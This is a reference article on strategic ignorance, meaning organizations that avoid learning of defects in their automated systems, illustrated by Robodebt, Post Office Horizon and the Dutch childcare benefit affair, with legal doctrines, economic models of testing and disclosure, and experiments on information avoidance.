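# Strategic ignorance in organizations that run flawed automated systems

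## What it means for an organization to avoid knowing

Strategic ignorance is the practice of not acquiring, completing or recording knowledge because having it would hurt one's own interests. Individuals do this when they put off a medical test or leave a bank statement unopened. Organizations have more ways to do it, because the employee who suspects a problem is often neither the person who could investigate it nor the person who would have to fix it.

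Strategic ignorance matters a good deal when an organization runs an automated system, because a defect repeats in every case of the same kind. One finding may oblige the operator to reopen thousands of past decisions. Government bodies have faced that prospect with benefit and accounting software. Companies that develop AI models face a similar prospect when a test result would trigger safeguards they have publicly promised.

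The term has a broader meaning in sociology. Linsey McGoey, who introduced it to that field in 2007, told New Humanist that she uses it to mean exploiting unknowns to gain or keep power. Her examples include companies that hid evidence of environmental harm. The definition above excludes hiding what one already knows, which is a different act from avoiding knowledge and takes different evidence to prove.

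### Three public systems

Robodebt was an automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments in Australia. The software took a person's wages from tax office records, averaged them over the fortnights they covered, and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the software sent a letter asking for an explanation. People who could not produce payslips or bank statements, sometimes from several years earlier, received a debt notice based on the average.

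Benefit law, however, based entitlement on income in each fortnight. In an invented example, a man earns $1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of wages above $100.

| | Fortnights 1–13 (in work) | Fortnights 14–26 (out of work) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wage | $1,600 | $0 |
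| Averaged wage ($20,800 ÷ 26) | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit he received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on his actual wage | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged wage | no claim made | $150 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | $350 |

He owes nothing, but the method produces a debt of 13 × $350, or $4,550. If *A* is a person's wage for the year and *y* the wage in a given fortnight, averaging misstates that fortnight by *A*/26 − *y*. These errors add up to zero over the year, but they do not cancel in the debt, because people draw benefits mainly in the fortnights when they earn little and the average is therefore too high. Someone on a constant wage all year would see no error. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher quoted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, said that the assumption of stable earnings was false and that "we have known this for a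 long time".

The Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion (all amounts for this case are in Australian dollars) from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from some 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy's 2021 judgment approving a first class-action settlement. Services Australia's *Information about income apportionment* dates the debts to between July 2015 and November 2019, while the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) puts the scheme's final end in mid-2020. About four in five of the scheme's reviews came after the beginning of 2017, according to the review counts in that response, and by then people were publicly arguing about its faults. Acting on earlier knowledge of those faults would have spared most of the people affected.

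In 1999 the Post Office, a state-owned company, began installing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software in branches across the United Kingdom. Bugs could make a branch appear short of money that nobody had taken, and the Post Office held its subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run branches, liable for the shortfalls. It demanded repayment, ended contracts and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases linked to Horizon, including some brought by other authorities. The Post Office had stopped these prosecutions by 2015. In 2024, with Horizon still in use, Parliament passed a law quashing convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

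The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount afterwards. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to select applications with a high risk of error for officials to check, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Officials then applied the benefit rules on an all-or-nothing basis, so a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family its benefit for the entire year. This affected tens of thousands of parents, many of them with a migrant background, and many fell deep into debt. The all-or-nothing practice ended in 2019, the administration stopped using the model in 2020, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Only the selection of families was automated. Officials made the recoveries, under a reading of the law that courts had upheld for years.

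### How an organization comes to know something

An organization has no mind, so "the department knew" is shorthand for what its people knew or what its records contained. In law, a rule must establish when a person's knowledge counts as the organization's. Mackie's *Corporate Groups, Common Officers and the Relevance of Capacity* describes the company as a creation of legal rules, with further rules that attribute people's actions and knowledge to it. A common rule in the United States, *respondeat superior*, treats what an employee does and knows on the job as the employer's own.

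The rule works badly when no single employee knows all the relevant facts. Diamantis, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, gives the example of someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96. They have all the information needed to say whether the total reaches five dollars, but they do not know the answer until they add the amounts and get $4.94. NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* applies the point to a bank whose employees know, between them, the facts about two $5,500 transactions. Those facts imply that the bank must report the pair, because together they exceed $10,000, but nobody knows this until someone adds the amounts.

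Some American courts deal with this by pooling what all the employees know, an approach called the collective knowledge doctrine. A federal appeals court endorsed it in a case against the Bank of New England, though Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) notes that not all other courts have followed. The worry is that pooling could lead to convictions of innocent firms. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* gives the example of an employee at a tax preparer who unknowingly files returns containing false information. On a broad reading of the doctrine, the firm could be convicted even if the cause was an honest failure of communication between two parts of the business. In Australia, according to LSJ, the High Court has recently clarified that judges may, in an appropriate case, attribute actions and intentions to a corporation directly from its systems,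 rather than through a natural person. That seems apt for automated decisions, since there may be no employee who made them.

An organization's formal knowledge is what outsiders could later show it knew, using records such as finished advice, minuted decisions and delivered reports. Much of what employees know is never recorded this way. For example, a lawyer who raises doubts by telephone may convince everyone on the call but leave nothing for an auditor to find. To count as formal knowledge, information generally has to reach someone with the authority to act on it or a duty to pass it on, in a form that the organization's procedures treat as complete.

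Anne Pulford of Australia's Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, told the Royal Commission on Robodebt that the department routinely obtained outside legal advice in draft, and that the officials who had requested it then decided whether to have it finalised (InDaily Queensland, *If legal advice isn’t what the government wants to hear*, 2022). In the case under discussion, the law firm Clayton Utz had sent a draft and the department had paid the bill, but nobody took steps to finalise it. The department's secretary said she did not become aware of the advice until November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*.

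Legal advice sometimes stays in draft for ordinary reasons, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) allowed for them. It recommended that Services Australia leave advice in draft only where questions remain open or the lawyers have yet to complete the paperwork. It also proposed that officials at both Services Australia and the Department of Social Services have three months to either finalise a draft or document their decision not to, with reasons. Officials could still choose not to get final advice under this rule, but they would have to record that choice.

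The form of legal advice matters this much because duties to act depend on it. These are obligations to fix, stop, disclose or report that arise once a defect is known. Australian agencies, for instance, must report significant legal issues and consult on and disclose legal advice under the government's Legal Services Directions. While the advice is a draft, an official can more easily persuade himself that such obligations have not yet arisen.

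How much an organization pays also depends on what outsiders can prove. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, which he considered quite different from proving that they should have known averaging was unreliable. (The weaker claim is close to what lawyers call constructive knowledge, which the law treats a person as having because they should have found something out.) The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants did not have in 2021. In June 2026 Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved a new settlement of up to $548.5 million, on top of the $112 million already paid. It covers a new claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew of the unlawfulness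 or were recklessly indifferent to it. Because the parties settled that claim, no court has decided whether it was true. Both hearings concerned the same events of 2015 to 2019, and they differed mainly in the documents available.

### Avoidance and its neighbours

Suppose a manager in a benefits agency hears from several caseworkers that the debt letters look wrong. If she orders a check, learns that the formula is faulty and hides the result from the ombudsman, that is concealment. If she hides nothing but lets the letters go out anyway, it is disregard. If the complaints arrive among several hundred others and she never connects them, the problem is overload, which nobody chose. If everyone concerned has looked at the formula and sincerely believes it is sound, it is honest error, which can last for years.

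In the narrower case of avoidance, the manager suspects the formula is faulty and could have somebody check it, but decides not to because a written finding would have to go to the minister.

Real cases can be hard to classify, partly because a single fact can support several readings. By the end of May 2017, an Australian tribunal had rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. Murphy pointed out that the Commonwealth neither heeded these decisions nor appealed them. If senior officials had read them, that looks like disregard. But the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also recommended systems for identifying significant tribunal decisions and alerting senior officials to them, and without such a system the decisions may never have reached them. An official who preferred not to know about the decisions, however, would have had no reason to build one.

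People in the same organization may also fall into different categories, which a single judgment of the organization can obscure. If an employee misleads a colleague, the employee is concealing something, while the colleague is truly ignorant and did not choose to be. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people over Robodebt and reached a separate conclusion on each. It found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading others, and it found no corrupt conduct by the other four.

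### Four devices

In the public cases, organizations avoid formal knowledge in four recurring ways. An organization can leave advice in draft, so that the lawyers' opinion exists but nobody senior has formally received it. It can avoid a review by refusing an offer of outside scrutiny or by never asking for it. It can narrow an investigation's terms of reference, the written statement of what reviewers may examine, so that their report is accurate but leaves out the suspected fault. It can also commission a technical inquiry through its lawyers, which may allow it to withhold the findings under legal privilege. Privilege is the right to keep confidential communications with lawyers, or material prepared for litigation, from opponents and courts.

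Legal privilege fits the definition of strategic ignorance less well than the other practices, because somebody has usually read the findings. Using it to keep a finished report from a court is closer to concealment. It becomes a way to avoid knowing when managers or directors use it as a reason not to receive the report themselves, or when lawyers advise against writing anything down.

All four devices also have legitimate uses. Reviews cost money, every investigation has to have limits, and clients need to be able to speak frankly to their lawyers. Finding one of these devices in an organization's files therefore proves little unless we know what the people who used it suspected at the time.

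### A working test

The test that follows is this reference's own, and no court or inquiry has adopted it. A case counts as strategic ignorance only if the evidence supports all four parts:

1. Somebody had grounds for suspicion, meaning a specific reason to think that the system was defective.
2. An inquiry was available that could have settled the matter or gone some way towards it.
3. Somebody chose not to make the inquiry, not to finish it or not to record it.
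4. Knowing would have triggered a consequence, such as a duty to repay, to disclose or to stop.

Honest error usually fails the first part of the test. Overload fails the third because nobody made a choice. Concealment and disregard also fail the third, because the organization completed the inquiry and had the answer. One person must also satisfy all the parts, or people who were talking to each other must satisfy them together. Otherwise, suspicion in one office and an unexamined refusal in another would add up to a guilty state of mind that nobody ever had, which is the same objection raised against the collective knowledge doctrine. The first three parts of the test resemble wilful blindness, the legal doctrine that treats someone who suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as if they knew it.

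The third part is usually the hardest to establish. A written refusal is good evidence, but more often there is only silence, such as a draft that nobody followed up or a question that nobody asked, and this could result from either avoidance or a busy office. The fourth part shows that there was a motive, but not that anyone acted on it. An official may have had every reason to fear the answer and still have failed to ask for a different reason, such as a change of job. Testimony or a candid email can show that the motive was the cause. Without either, that remains an inference.

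There is also a bias in the other direction. McGoey told New Humanist that the most successful examples of strategic ignorance are the ones nobody can detect, so the known cases are mostly those in which the avoidance eventually failed. A case that does not meet the test may be innocent, or someone may have been careful not to leave evidence.

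## Economic and legal models of when ignorance pays

The working test requires that knowing would have triggered a consequence. Without one, there is little reason to turn down information that costs nothing. Suppose a woman owns a machine, will suffer alone if it fails, and gets an offer of a free inspection. She can always accept the report and then do what she would have done anyway, so on average it cannot leave her worse off. If some possible finding would change her plans, it leaves her better off. The statistician I. J. Good published a well-known proof of this in 1967. Where *u* is her payoff, *a* the action she picks and *x* what the inspector finds:

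E[ maxₐ E(*u* | *a*, *x*) ] ≥ maxₐ E(*u* | *a*)

On the left she picks her action after seeing the result, and on the right she commits to one beforehand.

The proof assumes that the inspection changes only what the decision-maker believes. A duty to act violates that assumption. An operator with a report on file can still carry on as before, but doing so exposes it to greater liability because a court or regulator can show that it knew about the flaw.

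### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an operator's system has a 30% chance of being defective. A perfectly accurate test costs 1. Repair costs 40, which might cover rewriting software, reopening old decisions or, for an AI developer, delaying a release. An unrepaired defect does 100 of harm to outsiders. The operator pays only part of this, since many victims never sue and some who sue lose. On average, it pays 90 if it knew about the defect and left it, and 30 if it did not know. It pays more if it knew because some claims and penalties depend on proof of knowledge, including misfeasance in public office, the new claim in the 2026 Robodebt settlement.

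If the operator bore all the harm itself, it would be in the position of the machine's owner. Leaving the system alone would cost 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, repairing it blind would cost 40, and testing first would cost 1 + 0.3 × 40 = 13, so it would test. But it bears only the liability:

| | No test | Test, and repair any defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the operator | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | 1 + 0.3 × 40 = 13 |
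| Cost to everyone, operator included | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 1 + 0.3 × 40 = 13 |

By not testing, the operator saves 4 and leaves everyone together 17 worse off. (Liability payments only move money from the operator to the victims, so they drop out of the bottom row.)

To get the general condition, let *p* be the chance of a defect, *t* the cost of the test and *F* the cost of repair. Let *U* be the expected liability for a defect the operator did not know about, and *K* the expected liability for one it knew about and left. An operator that finds a defect pays the smaller of *F* and *K*, which here is *F*. Testing therefore costs *t* + *pF* and not testing costs *pU*. The operator tests when

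*U* > *F* + *t*/*p*

which with these numbers means 40 + 1/0.3, or 43.3. The actual figure is 30.

Making the test free removes only the *t*/*p* term. The operator still refuses the test whenever *U* is below *F*. In this example, accepting would cost it 0.3 × 40 = 12 and refusing costs it 9, so it would pay up to 3 to avoid receiving a correct answer, which reverses Good's result.

Raising only the penalty for leaving known defects in place does not encourage testing. If *K* rises from 90 to 900, neither column of the table changes, because an operator that has tested repairs the defect and never pays *K*. Raising a low penalty can even discourage testing. At *K* = 35, an informed operator would leave the defect and pay the penalty, so testing would cost it 1 + 0.3 × 35 = 11.5. At *K* = 90, it would repair the defect, but the cost of becoming informed would rise to 13. Abolishing the extra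 penalty for known defects would not help outsiders either. With *K* and *U* both at 30, the operator would lose nothing from a free test, but it would leave any defect it found. The duty to repair known defects is worth keeping, and the problem is how little the operator pays for unknown ones.

When *U* is below *F*, the more strongly an operator suspects a defect, the more reason it has not to test. Testing makes the operator worse off by *t* + *p*(*F* − *U*), which is 1 + 10*p* in the example. That comes to 4 when the chance of a defect is 30%, and 7 when it is 60%. When *U* is above *F*, stronger suspicion makes testing more attractive.

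The example assumes that the operator acts like a single person, cares only about average cost and knows the chance of a defect. It also assumes that the test never errs, that repair removes all the harm, and that nobody outside the organization can run the test. Finally, it assumes that refusing to test costs nothing and leaves no evidence that might later count against the operator. An operator that fears a ruinous judgment, or expects to lose customers if a defect surfaces, has a higher *U* and may test after all. But the person who decides may have less reason to test than the organization does. A manager who would have to find the 40 in this year's budget, and who will have changed jobs before anyone sues, faces a large *F* and a *U* close to zero.

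The example leaves out that real operators can also choose an undemanding test. *Test Design*, a theoretical study of certification, concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a social planner could improve matters by raising the passing standard.

If early discovery cuts the cost of repair from 40 to 20, testing costs 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7, less than the 9 for not testing, so the operator tests. The break-even repair cost is 26.7. The operator also has reason to test if an unknown defect is likely to come to light anyway, because it would then have to pay for the repair on top of the liability. With repair back at 40, testing costs less than not testing if the chance that a defect will come to light is more than one in three.

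For automated decisions, *F* tends to rise with delay, because the repair includes correcting every past case. If the software fix costs 10 and each year of old decisions adds another 10, *F* is 20 after one year and testing pays. After two years *F* is 30, which is above the break-even point, so testing no longer pays. This assumes *U* stays at 30. If liability for unknown defects grew just as fast, the operator would keep testing. An organization that would have welcomed a review at launch can therefore have good reason to refuse one later, even if its people are as honest as before.

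### What economists have found about testing and disclosure

Economists came to this problem by asking whether the law should make sellers disclose what they know about their products. According to the best-known result, it need not. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes how the seller with the best product reveals its quality to stand out, then the second-best does the same, and so on until buyers can safely assume that any seller still silent has the worst product. This "unraveling" requires sellers to know their products' quality already, so the result does not show whether they would choose to learn it.

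In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) conclude that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers who know that testing is easy take silence as bad news, and a seller who has not tested cannot prove it. But if disclosure is mandatory and sellers obey the rule, buyers can infer from silence that a seller has not tested, so they treat the product as average. Not testing becomes useful to sellers because the duty to disclose makes their ignorance believable.

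The finding that a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing does not mean that every seller under such a duty stops testing. The model is also narrow. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, note that it assumes testing is free and that nobody can use the results to improve what is for sale. The finding therefore does not depend on the expense of testing, although Dranove and Jin's survey presents it as if it does. The survey gives the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish them.

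Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers. Writers often cite his work for nearly the opposite conclusion. A seller who can hide bad results will pay for tests whose only use is to get a better price, so in this model it is an improvement that a duty to disclose reduces testing. Buyers, however, may need the freedom to keep quiet if they are to look for valuable information at all. The law broadly follows this division. As Dari-Mattiacci, Onderstal and colleagues observe in *The Value of Silence*, sellers must generally disclose hidden defects, while buyers generally have no comparable duty to disclose good news.

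Shavell assumed that before any investigation the seller knows no more than the buyer. This poorly describes an operator that has already received many complaints. Bar-Gill and Porat drop the assumption, using the example of a homeowner who suspects that there is water under the foundations. If a survey found water, she or the next owner could fix the damage. Under mandatory disclosure, however, the owners with the most reason for suspicion do not investigate, because by staying ignorant they can pass for owners of sounder houses. Owners of sound houses investigate too much, to set themselves apart. The duty therefore discourages investigation of the houses that most need it, just as the incentive to refuse a test grew with suspicion in the worked example.

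In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, mandatory disclosure still does better than voluntary disclosure, because an owner free to keep quiet would never pass on the bad news that the buyer needs in order to make repairs. Voluntary disclosure can do better in some cases, for instance if the seller can make repairs before the sale or if the buyer can treat the whole property without knowing whether anything is wrong. Bar-Gill and Porat also propose a compromise that requires the seller to disclose, but only after signing the contract. The seller then has more reason to investigate than under ordinary mandatory disclosure, and the buyer still learns about any defect the seller finds.

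Of these models, *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010), which concerns dangerous products, is the closest to the case of a defective system. A firm can pay to learn how much harm its product causes on average. It is not liable for that harm, but buyers pay less for a product they believe to be harmful. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Buyers pay silent firms less, but because some of those firms never tested, a firm with bad results still gets a better price than it would if buyers knew them.

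A hypothetical example shows how much the disclosure rule can matter. A firm with no production costs sells 10 − *price* − *h* units, where *h* is the harm per unit that buyers expect. At the price that maximizes profit, it earns (10 − *h*)²/4. The true harm per unit is either 0 or 4, with equal probability.

If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests earns either 25 or 9, an average of 17. A firm that does not test earns 16 because buyers expect harm of 2, so the test is worth 1 to the firm.

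Suppose instead that disclosure is voluntary and that testing is cheap enough for two-thirds of firms. Half of the firms that test get bad results and stay silent, as do all the firms that never tested. Half of the silent firms therefore sell products with a harm of 4, and the other half sell products with an average harm of 2. Buyers expect a harm of 3, so a silent firm earns 12.25. A firm that tests has an even chance of earning 25 or 12.25, an average of about 18.6, so the test is worth about 6.4. A firm that could test for 3 would do so under the voluntary rule but not the mandatory one.

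Polinsky and Shavell prove that information is always worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure. Testing is more profitable because the firm can hide bad results, and not testing is less profitable because buyers suspect the firm of hiding something. Either rule can be better for society, since voluntary disclosure leads to more testing but keeps the worst results from buyers. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better. They also assume that the state can at least sometimes discover whether a firm has information, using subpoenas and testimony under oath. A disclosure duty does little against a firm that keeps its findings out of the record.

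In their model, mandatory disclosure makes firms test less, but information still has a positive value and no firm would refuse a free test. In the worked example, the operator refuses because knowledge brings an expensive repair or a higher liability, on top of any lost sales. Their treatment of strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm however careful it was, helps to explain the difference. Customers who know they will be fully compensated need not worry about the risk, so the choice of disclosure rule no longer matters and firms still have an incentive to learn. In the example, strict liability with full recovery would set both *U* and *K* at 100. Not testing would then cost the operator 30, compared with 13 for testing.

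A related problem arises when a company polices its own staff. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) argues that fining companies for employees' crimes has two opposing effects. Monitoring deters some crimes, which reduces the fines, but it also uncovers others, and what the company finds may reach the government. Suppose that without monitoring employees commit ten crimes a year, the government detects 20% of them, and the fine for each is 100, for an expected total of 200. With monitoring they commit six, but the government detects half, and the total rises to 300. Doubling the fine would double the gap. If monitoring raised the detection rate only to 30%, the total would be 180, and a higher fine would encourage the company to monitor. The perverse effect therefore appears only when monitoring raises the number of crimes the government detects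 (from two to three in the first case), even though employees commit fewer.

Arlen considered several remedies, including lower fines for companies that monitor properly and a legal privilege for what they find. American states have tried such privileges for environmental audits, and researchers have measured the results.

### Negligence and constructive knowledge

In the worked example, the law has to raise *U*, the operator's liability when it did not know. Negligence law does this without requiring proof of what the operator knew. A claimant has to show that a reasonable operator would have taken more care, and reasonable care can include finding out whether the system is flawed. In the example, a test costing 1 would have cut the expected loss from 30 to 12, so a court weighing costs against benefits should find the refusal to test negligent.

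American courts have long reasoned this way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that an entire industry may fall short of reasonable care. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), another appeals court held manufacturers of asbestos insulation to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products.

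*Borel* is an example of constructive knowledge. An English judge set out the grades of knowledge in *Baden v Société Générale* (1983), a case about misapplied trust money. They run as follows:

1. actual knowledge;
2. shutting one's eyes to the obvious;
3. wilfully and recklessly failing to make the inquiries that an honest and reasonable person would make;
4. knowing circumstances that would have indicated the facts to such a person;
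5. knowing circumstances that would have led such a person to inquire.

Lawyers usually reserve the term constructive knowledge for the last two. Later judges found the scale too finely divided to apply, and one senior judge advised forgetting it in cases about accessories to a breach of trust. Still, it shows that the difference between deliberate avoidance and carelessness is one of degree.

Whether negligence liability gives operators a reason to investigate their systems depends on how courts define negligence. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, compared several versions of the rule. A rule that requires people to acquire the right amount of information, or judges their care as if they had, leads them to acquire that amount and take the right level of care. Under other versions, people may acquire too much information or too little. If a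 court considers only whether an operator acted sensibly given what it knew, the operator has a reason to learn less about its system.

Even a well-designed rule has gaps. In the example, the operator would test only if victims recovered, on average, more than 43 percent of the harm. Someone with a wrong debt notice for a few hundred dollars seldom sues, and a claimant who does must show what a test would have found, often from records that only the operator holds. Constructive knowledge is also not enough where a claim requires actual knowledge, a distinction that Murphy drew in approving the first Robodebt settlement.

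Legislators can base duties on something easier to prove than knowledge, such as the information a company has. The US Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company to report once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. Under the Act's regulations, a company is generally treated as having information once it reaches an employee who could be expected to understand its significance, and the information should normally reach the chief executive within five days. These rules make it harder to keep bad news at lower levels of the company, but they don't address the failure to run a test in the first place.

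Regulators can order companies to run tests, but only if they know which tests to require. A company can therefore comply fully and still avoid a test whose result it fears. Polinsky and Shavell mention rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to flames but not the toxicity of the smoke.

### Wilful blindness

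The doctrine of wilful blindness directly addresses the deliberate avoidance of knowledge. Its leading American statement is the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*. SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check its design against existing patents, but did not tell him the design was copied from SEB's. He missed SEB's patent and gave a favourable opinion.

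That opinion resembles the report of a review with narrowed terms of reference, because the lawyer answered honestly on the facts he had, but his client had made sure he didn't know the important fact.

SEB accused Pentalpha of inducing others to infringe its patent. The Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe, and that wilful blindness can substitute for that knowledge. A defendant is wilfully blind if they subjectively believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The justices rejected the lower court's looser test, deliberate indifference to a known risk, because it could cover someone who knew of a risk but took no active steps to avoid learning more. They also distinguished wilful blindness from negligence and from recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk.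 Pentalpha lost even under the stricter test. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that courts should not stretch a statute by treating it as such.

The doctrine also changes the calculation in the worked example. Suppose a court would find an operator that refused the test wilfully blind with probability *w*, and would then charge it 90 instead of 30. The operator's expected liability for an untested defect becomes 30 + 60*w*. This exceeds 43.3, the level above which the operator would test, once *w* is above about 0.22. The penalty for known defects now also affects the decision to test, because an operator that never looked might have to pay it. With *w* at only 0.1, the operator would test if that penalty rose above about 163. Heavier penalties for knowing violations therefore do deter avoidance, provided that courts sometimes find operators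 that refuse to test wilfully blind.

But the operator in the example would probably not count as wilfully blind, because few people would call 30% a high probability. (The Court gave no figure.) Testing is worth its cost to society once the probability reaches about 1.7%, which is *t* divided by the 60 saved when repair prevents 100 of harm. If the probability is between 1.7% and whatever a court counts as high, an operator can refuse to test without being wilfully blind. The defendant must also personally believe that the probability is high, so a manager who sincerely thinks the complaints are nonsense is not wilfully blind, however unreasonable that view is.

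The requirement of deliberate action leaves a gap, since organizations often avoid knowledge by doing nothing. Even an explicit instruction can be a borderline case. Some technology companies have allegedly told their engineers not to read other people's patents. In *Nonend Inventions v. Apple* (2016), a federal court in Texas held that such a policy does not by itself amount to wilful blindness, but in *Motiva Patents v. HTC* (2019), another judge of the same court let a claim based on that kind of policy go ahead. Wilful blindness is harder still to establish when nobody followed up a draft.

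In *The Star Sea* (2001), an English marine insurance case, the House of Lords held that ignorance counts as knowledge only when someone suspects specific facts and deliberately decides not to confirm them. Even gross negligence was not enough. Deciding not to ask can satisfy this rule without any further act of evasion, but someone still has to prove that the decision was made.

### Knowledge spread across employees

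These models are harder to apply when one employee has the suspicion and another makes the decision. The Bank of New England case shows the appeal and limits of pooling employees' knowledge. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that sum, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another a second part and a third the rest, the bank knew all of it.

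In 1987 the appeals court approved that instruction, reasoning that companies divide up their knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so. But the prosecution also had to prove that the bank had acted wilfully, which the jury could infer if the organization as a whole had been flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties. Some lawyers therefore read the case as one about wilful blindness. On that reading, pooling employees' knowledge can establish what the company knew, but not that it had a guilty state of mind.

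Another federal appeals court made the same distinction in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The government had sued a contractor under the False Claims Act over its certification that it had no conflicts of interest. The court set aside the jury's finding that the company had knowingly made false claims, because the judge's instructions allowed jurors to infer that knowledge by combining innocent facts known to different employees. The Act already covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so the government could still argue that the company should have had a better system for detecting conflicts.

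English criminal law traditionally favoured companies even more. Under *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), a company has a guilty mind only if someone who counts as its directing mind has one, and a shop manager did not count. This gives senior staff a reason to avoid hearing bad news from their subordinates. In 2023 Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes to cover senior managers, but it still excludes staff below them.

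As a compromise, Australia's federal Criminal Code allows a court to find a company negligent by adding together the conduct of any number of its employees, and to find that the company intended or knew of an offence if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the breach. Combining employees' conduct to prove negligence seems easier to defend than combining what they knew to prove the company's knowledge. The usual complaint against a company whose departments never talk to each other is that it organized itself badly, which can be true even if nobody meant any harm.

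### Directors' duties to monitor

Company law applies a different test to directors, based on whether they arranged to hear about problems. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the duty to do so dates from the *Caremark* decision of 1996, and the state's supreme court restated it in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system for reporting and control, or if they set one up but consciously failed to oversee it and so kept themselves from learning of problems.

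For many years claims of this kind almost always failed. Then in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the same court allowed one to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. A shareholder used his right to inspect company records and found no sign in the minutes that the board had discussed the warnings. The court drew an inference in his favour from that omission. Two years later a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim over Boeing's 737 MAX, and the directors settled for $237.5 million.

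In these two cases the lack of records hurt the directors, whereas the worked example assumes that ignorance leaves no evidence. When a risk is central to the business, having no records about it can now count as evidence against the directors.

The duty is still weak. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so directors who genuinely try to set up a reporting system are usually safe even if it works badly. The rule about ignored warnings also gives directors some reason to prefer a system that filters out most warnings, since they cannot consciously disregard what they never receive. Damages compensate the company for its losses, which may be far smaller than the harm to the public, and directors seldom pay them personally because insurers usually do. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, connects the limited effect of civil liability on managers with the common expectation that criminal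 law will discipline them. But criminal law usually requires proof of what a particular manager knew.

No close equivalent exists for government departments. Australian law requires the head of a federal agency to maintain systems of risk oversight and internal control, but a department has no shareholders who could demand its minutes and sue.

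## Laboratory experiments on people who avoid information

An operator facing liability can have a financial reason not to test its system. Researchers have run experiments to see whether people also avoid knowledge when nobody could sue them or even find out what they did. Most use a version of a game in which players can check for free whether a choice that earns them more will hurt a stranger.

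### The hidden-payoff game

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) introduced the game in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. They paired students who never learned each other's identity and played only once. One student in each pair, the decider, chose between two options that set earnings for both the decider and the other student, the recipient. In the plain version, the decider saw all the amounts. Option A paid the decider $6 and the recipient $1, while option B paid each of them $5. Choosing B cost the decider $1 and gave the recipient $4 more. Spiekermann (2013) reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that 74% of deciders chose B.

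In the hidden version, the recipient's earnings depended on which of two equally likely cases applied:

| | Interests conflict (decider / recipient) | Interests agree (decider / recipient) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| Option B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

Deciders knew about both cases and could see that A always paid them $6 and B always paid them $5. They could find out which case they were in just by clicking a button, but 44% did not, and 86% of those who did not click chose A. Among the deciders who clicked and found that interests conflicted, only 25% chose A.

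A is the sensible choice for a decider who has not looked. The recipient gets $3 on average either way, so choosing B costs the decider a dollar without helping the recipient on average. It is harder to explain why so many deciders did not look. A decider who looks and then picks whichever option is better for the recipient earns $5.50 on average instead of $6, and the recipient's average rises from $3 to $5. Giving up 50 cents so that the recipient gains $2 is the same rate of exchange that most deciders accepted in the plain version.

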